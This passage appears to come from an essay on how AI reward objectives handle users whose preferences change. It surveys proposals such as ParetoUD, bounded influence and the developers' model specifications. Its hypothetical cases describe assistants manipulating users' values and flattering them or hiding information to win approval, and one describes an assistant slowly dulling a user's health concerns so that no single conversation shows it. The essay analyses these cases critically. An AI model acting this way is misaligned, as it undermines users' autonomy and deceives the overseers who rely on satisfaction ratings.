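| Initial reward | The person when the AI starts | Locks in early preferences, and makes Derek miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | Cannot help her become better than that, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
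| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the AI may not alter how her preferences develop | Often leaves the AI with nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Favours tricks that work immediately, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version of the person that somebody has chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose, and the AI may still turn her into someone else |
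| ParetoUD | Every self she could become | Often permits nothing |

Judging by the final self leads to strange behaviour in Derek's case, even though people often understand their lives better in hindsight. The assistant's best policy by this standard is to push him into poetry at every step except the last, when it leaves him alone. His old ambition then returns in time for him to approve of the years he hated.

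Developers seldom choose one of these objectives deliberately, but Carroll and colleagues argue that current training methods come close to several of them. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning count clicks as they happen, so they serve the person at each moment. Chatbot developers usually train the model to produce the answers people prefer after reading them. This resembles final reward, and it can teach a model to win approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Other developers might first learn a user's preferences and then train the system on long simulated conversations, which would serve the initial self, as Charlie's chatbot does.

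These matches are approximate, because none of the methods was built with changing preferences in mind and the ratings usually come from many people, some of whom are judging conversations they took no part in. But the matches suggest that a developer may already have favoured one of Ruth's selves without ever having thought about them.

Limiting how far ahead the AI plans removes some of the danger. An AI that plans only two steps ahead has no reason to convert the original Bob. But a system that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, which pleases users now but makes them distrust later recommendations. A system that looks further ahead can learn to avoid clickbait, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, Carroll and colleagues prove that in a simple class of problems, where the person has two possible states of mind and influence is irreversible,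 a long enough horizon always favours influence if the new self gives higher average scores.

It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. Some recommenders pick one video at a time, but choose the one they predict will lead to the longest session. Developers then retrain the system on the sessions it produced, and repeat. If its predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up behaving as it would if it planned the whole session in advance.

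Coherent extrapolated volition falls under privileged reward, because it judges everything by the wishes of one idealised version of the person. Carroll and colleagues don't object to this if a designer can find a version that leads to good behaviour, but they doubt that anyone can in practice, because nobody can put a real person into an ideal state of mind and ask her what she wants, and existing methods for correcting people's answers are poor.

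For Ruth, much depends on when the AI extrapolates from her mind. If it does so only when she is 40, it can't score better by making her easier to please. But it would ignore anything she later learned that the extrapolation had missed, and it could still change her as a side effect, as Derek's assistant does. If it extrapolates again every year, it takes account of what she has learned, but also of any changes the AI itself has caused in her. Natural shifts reward is a compromise that uses the values she would have had without the AI, but after 35 years nobody could check a guess about who she would have become.

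### What every possible self would accept

ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability"). The AI may follow a policy π only if every possible self thinks it at least as good as doing nothing:

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing), for every θ.

Here EU_θ is the expected total when R_θ scores every step. The AI discards any passing policy that it could improve for one self without making things worse for another.

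The rule works well when the selves agree on something. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI can persuade Taylor to do either. The undecided Taylor would be happy with either career, the cook prefers cooking, and the teacher prefers teaching, but all three selves think that staying stuck is the worst outcome. The rule therefore allows the AI to encourage either career, though it doesn't determine which. It also allows changes that benefit every self, like the transfer between periods that all three of the saver's selves preferred, without comparing one self's scores with another's.

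Under this rule, the original Bob vetoes every policy that includes an exposure, because each exposure is worth 110 less to him than inaction. That seems right, but the numbers are the same for Diana, so the rule also forbids the trainer to nudge her. It would stop Alice's assistant from calming her into eating fast food, since the Alice who asked for help would object. But if the contented Alice scored reminders about vegetables below silence, the rule would also stop the assistant from reminding her.

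The AI also faces more vetoes as it becomes more capable, because the rule counts every self that some policy could produce, including selves that only manipulation would create. A simple assistant might be able to turn Ruth into a saver or a spender. A very persuasive one might also be able to turn her into a nun, a gambler or someone who thinks all medicine is wicked, and each of these selves gets a veto. The rule therefore allows the more persuasive AI to do less for Ruth, even if it never intends to change her.

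Doing nothing isn't entirely neutral either. If Ruth is becoming addicted to gambling, the addicted self she would become without help can veto that help. It also isn't obvious what counts as doing nothing when the AI already manages her fund. If she asks for the money at 41, doing nothing could mean leaving the account closed or carrying out her instruction as the AI normally would. The choice of baseline determines which self has to justify a change.

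Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either accept a very cautious AI or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They are fairly hopeful, because people without a complete theory of how to help friends whose preferences change still help them.

### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) assume that influence is unavoidable and not always bad. Schools and doctors change what people want on purpose, and a chatbot changes people whether or not its developers intend it to. Kanwal and Tran object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations.

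Experiments on social media have been cited as evidence that ordinary design choices affect people on a large scale. In one experiment with 689,003 Facebook users, changing which posts people saw changed the emotions they expressed, although nobody sent them persuasive messages. In another, people who gave up Facebook before the 2018 American elections followed the news less, became less polarised and reported greater well-being. Neither experiment tested whether a system trained to please people learns to lower their standards, and expressing a sadder mood isn't the same as acquiring new values. More relevant research, on recommender systems, found that recommendations made people's consumption more alike over time but didn't leave them more satisfied.

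Kanwal and Tran describe a person's preferences as having four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. They would let the AI try to improve a person's well-being, but only within five limits:

- *Inner coherence.* The AI should not cause lasting conflict between the layers.
- *Reflective endorsement.* At the end of the period, the person should not think that some readily available alternative would have been better.
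- *Bounded influence.* Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have been under some baseline.
- *Epistemic integrity.* Factual errors that shape her preferences should not grow.
- *Empowerment.* When the AI is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

The first two limits would do little for Alice. She originally wanted both fast food and good health, and the assistant ended that conflict by weakening her concern for her health. Her preferences became more coherent, and the contented Alice endorses the result. Kanwal and Tran judge endorsement by the preferences the person has at the end, so the endorsement limit has the same weakness as final reward. Epistemic integrity would protect her if the assistant had misled her, but not if she kept her beliefs and cared less about her health.

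Bounded influence would therefore have to provide most of the protection. At each step, Kanwal and Tran measure the gap between the preferences the person is expected to have with the AI and those she would have had under the baseline. They cap both the gap at any one step and the sum of the gaps over time. Suppose Alice's concern for her health would have stayed at 80 out of 100 under the baseline, and the caps are 10 points in any month and 60 points in total. An assistant that lowers her concern to 70 and keeps it there adds 10 points to the total each month, so it exceeds the total cap in the seventh month.

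This would stop Alice's assistant, but it would also stop a good one. A lasting change of a single point uses up the same budget in five years, even if Alice wanted the change and never regrets it, so an assistant that served her for life could hardly help her grow. The monthly cap is also meant to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits only the distance from the baseline, so the AI could move her the full 10 points in the first month.

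Kanwal and Tran present the limits as a starting point and leave open the caps, the measure of distance and the baseline. They suggest that a tutoring system might use a human tutor as its baseline. They acknowledge that comparing the person with how she would have developed alone is inadequate when she was already heading towards addiction or violence, so the designer still has to decide which changes are improvements.

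### A good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI should meet the standards of its social role instead of trying to satisfy preferences. It argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these preferences vary with context and over time. When a person's preferences conflict, it is unclear what it means for an AI to match them. Under this proposal, a general assistant should behave as a good assistant would, by standards that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on.

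This standard handles Alice's case better than any of the eight objectives does. A dietitian who talked patients out of caring about their health would be a bad one, even if the patients were satisfied, and we can see this without comparing the early Alice's scores with the late Alice's. Under the same standard, a trainer may nudge Diana but nobody may convert Bob, because the roles differ even though the numbers in the two cases are the same.

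Role-based standards help less when the role includes competing duties. A good financial adviser respects a client's instructions and also protects her from ruin, and advisers disagree about when the second duty should prevail. If Ruth wants to give everything to the religious order at 70, the role's norms could require the AI to slow her down, check that nobody is pressuring her and make sure she keeps enough to live on. They probably wouldn't settle whether the AI should honour what she said about the order at 40. The people negotiating the standards also bring their own views about old age and religion, so they may reproduce the disagreement between Ruth's selves.

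### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, includes rules for handling the gap between what a user asks for and what she might want on reflection. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation.

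The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the central passage, in which OpenAI warns against two mistakes. The first is optimising for immediate approval, which fails people in the cases they didn't foresee. The second is privately deciding what someone "really" wants, which substitutes the model's judgement for theirs. OpenAI therefore wants the model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, to consequences she has overlooked or to a chance to think more carefully. The model may point out that she could regret sending an angry email, or that a choice that seems harder now better serves her deeper commitments. It must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made".

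Under this rule, the model uses extrapolation to choose what to say and leaves the decision to the user. This is close to Yudkowsky's advice for friends, which is much more restrained than his proposal for a very capable AI. If Ruth asked for her money at 41, the model could tell her how she is likely to feel at 75, and would then do as she asked. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's position as warning people that they are being foolish but letting them go ahead.

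Alice's case is harder because she asked the assistant in advance to refuse her. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection explains how the model should use earlier conversations and memories to understand a user's preferences. An assistant that remembers Alice's first request should presumably mention it when she orders fast food. But remembering it doesn't settle which request should take priority. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case because the sender will probably be grateful for the warning by the next morning.

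The rule about predicted decisions also doesn't prevent slow influence. An assistant could follow all of Alice's instructions and still calm her worries a little in each of several hundred conversations. Another of the Model Spec's five values applies more directly. Newsroom America describes it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, and an assistant that dulled Alice's concern for her health wouldn't be doing that. But developers would have to follow Alice for months to detect this, because each conversation could look fine on its own.

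Anthropic takes a different approach in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue, and thinks the difference has grown with the latest revision. An approach based on character shares something with Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal of a good assistant. It may handle unforeseen cases better, but Ruth will find it harder to predict whether the AI will open the fund.

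Neither rules nor character will protect Alice unless training instills them in the assistant. OpenAI says that its current models don't yet fully follow the revised Model Spec and that it is exploring new training methods, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). If developers check their progress by asking users how satisfied they are, the contented Alice will rate the assistant highly even if it has changed what she wants.
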